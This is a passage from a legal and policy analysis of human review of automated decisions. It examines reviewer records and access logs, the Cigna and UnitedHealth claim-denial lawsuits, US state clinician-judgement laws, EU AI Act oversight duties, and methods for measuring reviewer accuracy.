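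A shop owner who writes in Maltese can use such a report to see whether the platform employs anyone who could have read her posts. The figures can also show that moderators have too little time to review posts carefully. Suppose a platform has 20 moderators for a language and claims that they reviewed 400,000 posts in six months. If each works 125 eight-hour days without breaks or meetings, they have an average of three minutes per post. That may be enough for a short comment but not for a long video. The report cannot show how long anyone spent on her posts.

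Some governments also list their algorithms in public registers. The UK government asks public bodies, through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe how people take part in decisions, what training those people need and how the public can appeal. The Dutch government's register also has an entry for human intervention. Most people don't know that a machine may have scored them. A benefits claimant can find this out from a register and ask whether the office followed the process it described.

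However, the office writes its own entry and describes how the process should work. In an entry for the Polish algorithm that sorted jobseekers, an office could have truthfully written that advisers were allowed to change the algorithm's categories, without mentioning that some managers discouraged or banned this. Private landlords and lenders do not have to appear in these registers.

### Objections to reasons and records

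The clearest drawback of records is the risk to reviewers. An official who refuses asylum claims or a moderator who closes accounts may face threats if people learn her name. Timestamps meant to expose rushed reviews also let managers watch their staff more closely. A manager might use them to discipline whoever reads files the longest, which could lead reviewers to rush more.

These are good reasons to restrict the disclosure of names and the use of timestamps for speed targets, but the recipient can learn a lot without a name. In Pankki S (C-579/21), a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to know when staff had consulted his data and for what purpose. He was not entitled to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the court had to consider the employees' own rights. An Amsterdam tenant could use the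 same right to ask when her landlord's staff had consulted her data. If the landlord's log showed that nobody had opened her file before the refusal, she would have strong evidence that Article 22 of the GDPR applied to the decision.

Companies are more worried about trade secrets. Crenshaw argues that scores often come from proprietary models and that disclosed scores could let people work out how the models operate. The US Chamber of Commerce wants deployers to disclose the categories of data behind a score instead of the score itself. The concern has some basis. If a model adds up 20 weighted inputs and a constant, someone with the exact inputs and scores of 21 suitably different people could calculate all the weights. One tenant with only her own score could not, and a more complicated model would require far more data. The risk is greater if people can repeatedly test counterfactuals,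 which is one reason to limit the number of tests.

This objection hardly applies to the reviewer. Nobody can reconstruct a scoring model from a record showing that an employee opened a payment ledger at 10:42 and closed it a minute later. The employee's reasons might occasionally reveal something sensitive, such as the detail that made an insurer suspect fraud, but the insurer could remove that detail. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Colorado's August draft let deployers withhold trade secrets but required them to tell the recipient they had done so.

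It is harder to prevent people from writing reasons afterwards to fit the result. A reviewer can click "confirm", open the file only when the tenant complains, then find a respectable ground for the refusal. He may even believe it was his reason all along. Software makes this easier. Colorado's October draft would have let a second reviewer use tools that only draft text, so a fluent justification might not have been the reviewer's own work. The adopted ban on AI assistance may stop this, depending on how the department interprets it.

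The deployer could establish the order of events by having the reviewer note the decisive evidence before the system lets her confirm the output, then locking the note so that later changes remain visible. This helps more than asking her for more detail, which does little because detail is easy to add. The access log provides a further check, since she cannot have relied on a document she opened only after the decision. These measures would not expose a reviewer who decided at a glance and then opened the right documents for show, but they would make the pretence take almost as long as a real review.

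Writing reasons takes time away from reading the case. An employee with two and a half minutes per case cannot write a careful paragraph for each, and will probably paste in a standard one. To prevent this in second reviews, Colorado's August draft required reasons specific to the evidence, not a recitation of the system's general logic. A tired reviewer could still reuse a template with a minor edit. Short notes on every case, with full reasons only after a challenge, seem a better use of the reviewer's time. The software can automatically record times and which documents were opened.

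### Who may see the records

The recipient needs the part of the record that concerns her own case. She should be able to see the reviewer's reasons, which documents he opened and when, and his job and training, though usually not his name. Without the list of documents, she could not tell whether he had missed an important one.

Colorado's August draft gave her less than this. After a second review, the landlord had to tell her the result, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons. It had to keep the timestamps and the rest of the record, but did not have to show them to her. If she suspected that the reasons were false, she would need someone else to check the record. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill, the attorney general enforces it, and a violation is a deceptive trade practice. Staney adds that the act creates no new right for individuals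 to sue. She would have to persuade the attorney general to look into a single lease, or obtain the record through some other lawsuit, such as a discrimination claim.

A regulator should be able to see everything, including reviewers' names, because it can compare reviewers across many cases and has less reason than an angry applicant to misuse the information. But it will examine few individual decisions, so its access cannot replace the recipient's. A court needs the full record only in a dispute, and it can keep trade secrets and the reviewer's identity confidential while it decides what the recipient may see.

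A right of access to the record of a review doesn't help a tenant if the landlord kept no record or deleted it before she complained. In the Amsterdam case about deactivated drivers, Uber lost because it could not show what its employees had contributed to the decisions. Courts could similarly presume from a missing record that nobody properly examined the tenant's case, unless the landlord proves otherwise. Without that presumption, a landlord that expected its reviews to look bad would have a reason to keep no records.

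## Professional standards for reviewers

If a record shows that a reviewer spent one second on a case, almost anyone would call that too little, but it is harder to say whether 90 seconds or five minutes would have been enough. Somebody has to set a standard for the job before a reviewer can fall short of it. Doctors and lawyers have long worked under such standards, and some reviewers of machine recommendations are doctors.

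### The parts of a professional standard

A full professional standard has five parts. Entry requirements keep out people who do not know enough. The professional has a duty to protect the interests of the person affected, and independence from her employer lets her act on that duty when it costs the employer money. A disciplinary body can stop her from practising. Liability allows people she harms through carelessness to sue her.

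| | Entry requirements | Duty to the person affected | Independence from the employer | Discipline | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor treating a patient | Licence | Yes | Partial, backed by professional ethics | Medical board | Malpractice claims |
| Doctor reviewing claims for a US insurer | Usually a licence | Disputed | Weak | Medical board, at least in some states | Rare |
| Official reviewing benefit claims | Set by the agency | Mostly the agency's duty | Weak | Mostly the agency | Mostly the agency's |
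| Employee in a leasing office | Set by the landlord | Little beyond discrimination law | None | The landlord | Mostly the landlord's |

In 1997, an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board could examine an insurance doctor's refusal to approve gallbladder surgery, because the refusal was a medical decision. Suing over such a refusal is harder. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) that patients in employer health plans generally cannot use state law to sue an insurer for carelessly refusing to approve treatment. They can claim the benefit itself, but rarely compensation for harm the refusal caused.

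Insurance doctors have years of training and can lose their licences, but they have much less independence than treating doctors. Their record gives some idea of how much a qualification achieves by itself.

### Cigna's denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the US health insurer Cigna rejected some of its customers' claims. Cigna had a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), that matched each test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If a claim did not match the list, software marked it for denial and a Cigna doctor signed the denial, often as part of a batch. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

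According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken her about five years of full-time work. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

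One of the rejected claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician who had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test.

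Cigna told ProPublica that its system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care as a result. Using software to match codes is reasonable, and a doctor who repeats the match by hand may add nothing. But van Terheyden's case depended on his symptoms and his doctor's suspicion, which were not on the list, so a reviewer could have helped him only by looking at more than the codes.

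Cigna did not want its doctors to do that because of the cost. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims had been cheaper. PxDx made denying them cheap. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. It added the test. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

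### What the Cigna case is about

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of their case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plaintiffs say that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, because they used the system. The court rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

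The court also held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of California law, which allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. At this stage, the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure, and it did not find that Cigna's doctors had actually worked this way.

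The plaintiffs lost their claim for the unpaid benefits. They can still argue that Cigna broke its duty to them by letting software decide, and ask the court to make it change its methods. Their complaint is close to that of Paul, the loan applicant whose correct refusal nobody checked. A policyholder may be able to object to the lack of a proper review without proving that Cigna should have paid. She has an advantage over Paul because her insurer had promised her a certain kind of reviewer.

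Kisting-Leung herself can no longer pursue this argument. Cigna submitted evidence that it sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to her or two other plaintiffs. The three suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but had no evidence of this, so the court accepted that PxDx had not processed their claims. Someone who wants to challenge a nominal review may fail at the outset if only the deployer knows whose cases were reviewed that way.

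In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the remaining plaintiffs describe the doctors' role as "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before agreeing to a denial. It also says its letters gave specific reasons and its doctors would reverse a denial if an appeal showed the care was necessary. This account does not mention reading the patient's medical record, so a doctor who did everything Cigna describes could still have missed the reason for van Terheyden's test.

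By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed, written arguments on this request would continue until March 2027.

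### UnitedHealth and the timing of reviews

The case against UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, concerns a tool that may influence doctors less directly. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with about six million others.

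A judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them, but the contract claims survived. As the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains, UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say that nH Predict made them instead. As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs rely on what the insurer told its customers about its reviewers.

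UnitedHealth Group denies this. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators at its subsidiary naviHealth may approve care but not refuse it. These coordinators are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals. If a coordinator cannot establish that more care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who receive eight to twelve weeks of training when they join. UnitedHealth says that only these physicians refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

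It does accept that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay. Suppose nH Predict estimates that a patient will need 16 days. The coordinator schedules a review for day 15, when she might otherwise have waited until day 25, and refers the case to a physician. The physician reads the whole file, never sees the estimate and honestly concludes that the patient can go home. The tool has still affected the outcome, because without it the review might have taken place ten days later. Insurers have to review long stays at some point, and UnitedHealth says its schedule is consistent with Medicare's rules. But a patient can have a careful, independent reviewer and still lose care because of when the review took place.

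Targets can have a similar effect. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if naviHealth measured this only as an average over many patients, a coordinator who kept approving longer stays would have had to worry about her job. She had a licence and the authority to approve care, but the target discouraged her from using them.

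The court evidently thought such incentives mattered. In March 2026, it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this kind of care. It also ordered documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement, but not the tool's source code. The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is suspicious, but it does not show whether the tool, the targets or some other change at naviHealth was responsible.

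The widely quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which are little evidence of whether the other 99,800 denials were wrong. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

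### Laws that require a clinician's own judgement

While these cases continued, several US states passed laws about insurers' use of software. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect how the insurer uses it.

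SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which avoids a potentially long dispute over what counts as an algorithm. In its answer to the California complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but under SB 1120 it would be enough that PxDx is software.

Colorado's HB 26-1139 belongs to the same group of laws, but their wording differs by state. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial for lack of medical necessity individually, using independent medical judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly". Nebraska only bars insurers from using an AI system as the sole basis for one. Nebraska's rule has the same gap as Article 22 of the GDPR, since an insurer could argue that a doctor's brief glance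 gave the denial a second basis. California's wording is stronger because it lists what a doctor must consider, so a patient can ask whether the doctor did so.

These laws also leave out many patients. States generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most US workers who get insurance through their jobs. They also have little power over private Medicare plans like Lokken's. Since 2024, federal rules have required those plans to base decisions about whether care is necessary on each patient's circumstances.

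### Whether the licence protected patients

The Cigna case suggests that a licence alone may not protect patients. California already required a licensed professional to make these decisions in 2022, when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. If the plaintiffs are right, the doctors met the licensing requirement and their patients gained almost nothing from it. Medical training can help a doctor recognise an unusual case, but only if the doctor reads the file. The second doctor in van Terheyden's case apparently did look at his records, but still missed something obvious, that nobody can document a deficiency before testing for it.

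The figures on appeals also support this. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials in requests for skilled nursing care that naviHealth had processed. The figure may include plans from insurers other than UnitedHealth, and appealed denials are not typical of all denials. But UnitedHealth's defence that physicians made every denial after studying the individual patient makes the figure harder to explain, because it would mean that the plans almost always reversed those physicians' decisions on appeal.

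None of this proves that licences are useless, because no study compares licensed and unlicensed reviewers with the same tool, workload and targets. The outside reviewer who helped van Terheyden was also a doctor, and without medical knowledge he might not have seen why the test was justified. Unlike Cigna's reviewers, he did not work for Cigna and had looked at the whole record. Expertise also helped in the mammogram experiment, but it did not prevent many errors.

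California's SB 1120 deals with part of this problem by requiring doctors to consider the patient's history. But it doesn't limit how many cases an insurer can give a doctor in a day or set a minimum time for each. An insurer could respond by adding a link to the medical record and a box that says "I have considered the patient's individual circumstances", while keeping its monthly scorecards. The doctor would then have to either tick the box without considering those circumstances or fall behind her colleagues.

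### Competence, training and authority in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for reviewers in many fields, most of which have no licensing. Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that build high-risk AI systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

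Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The support requirement may be the most useful. A reviewer with 2.4 minutes per case and no access to the file may be competent and have formal authority, but it is hard to argue that she has the support she needs. However, Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a deployer would probably cite it against anyone who asked for smaller caseloads.

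The act sets entry requirements for reviewers, as a profession would, but provides only a little of a profession's independence. It gives the reviewer no personal duty to the recipient and creates no body that can discipline her. Article 14(5) shows that legislators can be more specific. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

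These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the amended timetable, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A European version of the Cigna case might fall outside the act. The act's list includes AI for pricing health insurance and for deciding who may receive public healthcare, but it does not clearly cover a private insurer's refusal to pay a claim. A list of codes written by people may not count as AI either, though a patient whose claim fails because of one is no better off than if a neural network had been used. The EDPS treats such fixed rules as automated decision-making too, because they raise the same problems for the person checking them.

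### Technical standards on oversight

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a company follows an official European standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Their work on the act's standards fell behind schedule, which was one of the European Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

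Even an excellent standard would leave a gap, because the presumption covers Article 14 but not Article 26(2). The presumption can help establish that a system has a working override button and a clear display, but not that the deployer gave anyone enough time to use them.

International standards have a similar limit. Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, for how they manage AI. ISO and IEC have a separate project, ISO/IEC 42105, for guidance on human oversight. A 42001 certificate might show that a landlord has a policy on training its leasing staff, but the tenant with the score of 52 would still not know whether the employee who confirmed her refusal had learned anything from the training.

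### Certificates, time and caseloads

One way to fill these gaps would be to certify reviewers. Levitina wants deployers to set skill and performance standards and check whether reviewers meet them, though she does not propose a licence. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks, for many uses of automated decisions. She argues that this assessment should cover the people who intervene as well as the software. An organisation's data protection officer, who has some independence from management, could monitor whether the organisation keeps to these standards.

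An advantage of this proposal is that a deployer could adapt the standards to each job. A loan reviewer needs to understand payslips, while someone reviewing eviction records needs to know how courts confuse one person with another. A single certificate for all reviewers would probably test general knowledge about AI, which is easier to examine but less useful. Levitina also wants criteria for reviewers' moral character. Good character is desirable in a reviewer but hard to test fairly, and an employer might decide that people who complain lack it.

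A minimum time per case addresses the workload directly, and it may cost less than insurers suggest. If Cigna's doctors had spent two minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours, or the work of about 31 full-time doctors for two months. At $150 an hour per doctor, this would have added $5 per denial. Fifteen minutes each would have required about 234 doctors and cost $37.50 per denial, still far less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save each time it refused a nerve test. But if a full review cost several hundred dollars, the insurer would do better to pay a small claim than to review it. Those patients would benefit, but everyone's premiums would have to cover the extra payments, including those for unnecessary tests.

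Time spent is a poor measure of review quality, and some cases need only seconds, such as a claim that someone accidentally submitted twice. A minimum review time is therefore more useful for flagging reviews that may be inadequate than for proving their quality.

A caseload limit leaves reviewers free to spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. Similarly, California hospitals may assign a nurse on a general medical ward no more than five patients at a time. Hospitals have to comply by hiring enough nurses, not by telling them to work faster. The main danger of limiting reviewers' caseloads is delay. If an insurer limits each doctor to 40 files a day but does not hire more doctors, patients will wait longer. A law could prevent this by treating a request as approved if the insurer misses its deadline. Automatic approval would work well for a blood test but would be risky for a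 loan, because the applicant may be unable to repay it.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the machine safely. The EU's Platform Work Directive and Colorado's draft rules both protect reviewers from punishment for their decisions. But an employer could still discourage disagreement without punishing any particular decision, by setting targets for how closely staff follow the machine, as UnitedHealth allegedly did. A ban on such targets would be fairly easy to enforce, because they are usually written down.

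Protecting reviewers from punishment for disagreeing is not enough if nobody has to act on their disagreement. The EDPS describes how Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm in 2020 to adjust students' grades. About 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so its members could not use their expertise to protect students whose grades were wrong.

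### Who takes the blame

Professional standards could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She developed the idea partly from accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where investigators and the press focused on the operators' mistakes.

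One example, from the EDPS, is Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which had software that sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Boeing assumed pilots would handle the unusual situations, but the pilots had inadequate training and little information about how the software worked. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. An inquiry limited to why the pilots failed to override the software would have overlooked the people who decided what pilots needed to know.

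Cigna's doctors could end up in a similar position. The press named several of them and reported how many claims each had denied. According to ProPublica, a former executive's team built the system, and another former official said the legal department approved it. If a medical board suspended the doctor who signed 121,000 denials, her replacement would receive the same batches and the same monthly scorecard, but the public might believe the problem had been solved.

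Still, unlike the pilots, a doctor who signs a denial without opening the file knows what she is doing. She might reasonably fear for her job, but excusing her completely would remove one of the few reasons she has to refuse. The threat of losing her licence can even help her, because she can tell her manager that signing unread files would end her career. The manager can give the files to someone else if she is the only one who objects, but that is much harder when every doctor on the team risks the same penalty.

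It seems fairest to hold people responsible for what they control. A medical board could discipline an insurer's doctor who falsely states that she has read a patient's record. The insurer should answer for the number of cases it gave her, the information on her screen and the targets in her contract. If she did her best within those limits but missed an error, the patient's claim should be against the insurer, which should not be able to use her signature as a defence.

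The lawsuits already mostly work this way. The defendants in both cases are companies, and the plaintiffs rely on the companies' own duties and promises. In the Cigna case, the insurer did not dispute that it was a fiduciary, which means the law required it to act in its members' interests when handling their claims. That duty does not depend on whether any individual doctor was careless. The EDPS likewise warns against adding a human to a process to deflect accountability. It suggests that if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as though it operated by itself.

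This approach also suits reviewers whose work will never become a profession. Few people would want a licensing board for leasing offices, and an exam would not have helped an employee who received only a score. The tenant would gain more from a rule that her landlord must give the employee the full report, enough time to read it and permission to call the court, and must answer to her if it fails to do so.

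## Quality control across many cases, and remedies when review fails

The tenant with the score of 52 can enforce a rule like that against her landlord only if she can show that the employee reviewed her case badly. An access log may show that he never opened her file. If he did open it, her case alone is weak evidence of a bad review, because good reviewers miss errors too. Of the machine's 100 errors in the lending example, Reviewer A missed 40, and Reviewer B, who approved every machine decision, missed them all. An applicant whose wrongful refusal was upheld on review could easily have had either reviewer.

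With ten such errors, the lender could tell A from B almost conclusively. B would miss all ten, while A would do so only about once in 9,500 tries (0.4¹⁰), if her misses are independent. The lender has hundreds of cases and can add its own test cases, so it could detect the difference in a few days. The applicant could probably never prove it.

### Mashaw's case for quality control

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. Lawyers came to see fair procedure as a set of opportunities, such as notice, a hearing and an appeal. Jerry Mashaw, whose argument about dignity came up earlier, studied the agencies that had to provide these opportunities. In "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974), he called the opportunities "inadequate to produce fairness in social welfare claims adjudication".

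*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) explains that Mashaw's objection concerned what a hearing requires of the claimant. A hearing works for someone who is assertive, knows the programme and can find and present the facts, or has a representative who can. Few welfare claimants fitted this description, and Mashaw thought it quite wrong for a judge to wait passively for them to make their case.

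Mashaw wanted the agency to look for its own mistakes by setting concrete standards for accuracy, speed and fairness and continually checking samples of its decisions against them. Where the same errors recurred, it would retrain people or provide more staff and money. Mashaw had developed the idea in a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) describes such management as an aspect of due process. On that view, an agency that gave every claimant a hearing but never checked its accuracy would still be treating claimants unfairly.

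Appeals give an agency only a partial view of its errors because, as Mashaw found, they are "mysteriously selective". Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) give several reasons in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report that updates his work for ACUS. People tend to appeal when they expect to win, and those without a lawyer often do not appeal at all. Hardly anyone appeals a benefit that an agency granted by mistake. Agencies also learn little from the appeals they do receive. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had noticed that its judges' decisions kept being sent back for much the same reasons, and that this had not changed the judges' behaviour much.

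Mashaw also thought that checking a sample could be better than checking everything. An agency that catches every error at the end has less reason to ask why the errors keep happening. The same is true when a person must approve every machine output before it takes effect. A leasing employee could correct one mistaken eviction record after another without anyone telling the screening firm that its software confuses people with the same name.

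### The veterans' appeals programme

Many agencies adopted some form of quality control, but for decades nobody rigorously tested whether it worked. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over benefits for US veterans. The board's roughly 90 judges decided around 50,000 cases a year. The board picked about 5% of their draft decisions at random for review by a team of its best attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it.

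Because cases were selected for checking at random, the checked and unchecked cases should have been alike in every other way. If the checks worked, veterans should have appealed the checked decisions less often, and the courts should have sent fewer back. Ames and colleagues compared more than 500,000 cases and found that the checked decisions did no better on either measure.

The board meanwhile told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from SIEPR, the Stanford research institute where one of the researchers works, attributes this high figure to the quality team's extreme deference to the judges when it counted errors. When veterans appealed decisions in which the team had found no errors, nearly three-quarters were still sent back. That is not the error rate for all the decisions the team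 cleared, but it is hard to reconcile with the team catching most legal errors.

The board had little reason to make the team stricter, because every error the team found lowered the accuracy figure that Congress saw. Ames and colleagues conclude that the board used the programme mainly to satisfy its overseers. David Ames, who had run the quality office, told SIEPR that it had produced "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

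Judges who know that any draft could be picked may take more care over all of them. The comparison would miss this effect because it would improve both groups equally, but it was probably small, given how many decisions were still sent back. The study also covers only one programme, which had a lenient standard, and Mashaw's proposal depended on the agency acting on what it found. Social Security seems to have acted on its findings more. According to Ho and colleagues, its checks showed that some persistent errors came from ambiguous policies, which it then clarified. In 2013 it also limited each judge to deciding 960 cases a year.

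In the early 1980s, Social Security's "Bellmon Review" singled out judges who granted benefits unusually often. Judges would have had good reason to fear granting benefits but not denying them. The programme led to a lawsuit and a political fight that ended it. A lender that re-examined only its approvals would put the same pressure on its reviewers.

### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

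Better review costs money, and the US Supreme Court's usual test for how much procedure the government owes people comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Social Security had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing. The Court held that it could do so, as long as he could have a hearing afterwards. To decide such questions, a court weighs three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
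- the risk of a wrongful loss under the present procedure, and how far an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

Suppose a machine proposes to stop 1,000 people's disability benefits and is wrong about 100 of them. The current reviewer catches 60% of the errors. A reviewer with more training and time would catch 80% and cost an extra $25 per case. For simplicity, assume both wrongly override the same number of correct proposals.

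| | Machine wrong in 10% of cases | Machine wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful terminations with the present reviewer | 40 | 4 |
| Wrongful terminations with the better reviewer | 20 | 2 |
| Extra cost | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Extra cost per wrongful termination prevented | $1,250 | $12,500 |

If benefits are $1,200 a month and an appeal takes six months, someone who wrongly loses them goes without $7,200. On these figures, paying for the better reviewer is clearly worthwhile with the worse machine but too expensive with the better machine.

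However, $7,200 is the wrong number to use, and *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) gives the reason. When an agency wrongly refuses a claim, taxpayers keep the money, so society loses the difference between what the money would have done for the claimant and what it does for everyone else. Mashaw's example is disability claims, which were worth about $30,000 on average and which the agency spent less than $500 each on deciding. A 1% gain in accuracy would seem to justify spending 60% more, but that calculation treats the whole $30,000 as a loss to society.

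Six months without benefits may do much less than $7,200 of harm to someone with savings, particularly if she gets the money in the end, but far more to someone without savings. According to the dissent in his case, Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and his whole family had to sleep in one bed. If many of the people in the example are in his position, even $12,500 per error could be a fair price.

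Mashaw also argues that some errors matter more than others. Refusing someone who obviously cannot work does great harm and is fairly easy to spot. Refusing a borderline claimant does less harm, in his view, and is expensive to detect, so an agency should concentrate on the clear cases. This is sensible advice about where to assign better reviewers, but it leaves borderline claimants less protected, even though the law entitles those who barely qualify to the same benefit as anyone else.

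The test has no obvious place for the value of being heard, or for what Dworkin calls moral harm. Soon after the ruling, Mashaw complained in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected questions of value.

It also binds only the government, so a tenant cannot use it against her landlord's leasing office. Even in court it has done little for tenants. Marcus and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has not decided an eviction case of any kind since 1974. But the same weighing is useful elsewhere, because a Colorado landlord that declines a second review as not commercially reasonable has to consider much the same factors.

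### Testing the reviewers

To use the test, a deployer needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. One way to find out is blind re-review, in which a second reviewer decides a random sample of finished cases without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision. A third person then looks at the cases where the two decisions differ.

Suppose a lender re-reviews 200 decisions and finds that 12 were wrong. About 6% of all its decisions are probably wrong, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. If 20 reviewers handled those cases, the sample has only about ten from each, which is far too few to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. Ho and colleagues suggest drawing more cases from groups where errors seem likely, such as applicants just below the threshold. The lender would then have to adjust its estimate of the overall error rate to account for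 oversampling those groups.

Blind re-review cannot expose an error that nobody can see in the file. If the leasing employee wrote down the court clerk's mistaken statement that the eviction was the tenant's, the second reader will believe it too. Blind re-review also cannot expose a mistake that everyone in the office makes, such as treating any eviction, however old, as decisive. The second readers' work needs checking too, and Ho and colleagues recommend comparing their scores with each other. They want these readers to be experienced, respected and independent, but admit that these aims conflict, since an outsider is more independent but usually knows less about the work.

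Planted test cases avoid some of this because the deployer already knows the answers. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. Ten planted errors would be enough to distinguish A from B. The deployer also has to plant correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every output would get a perfect score.

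Reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases, and a deployer that wants a good result can plant easy ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught far more of the wrong digits than of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Test cases are also of little use for borderline predictions, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

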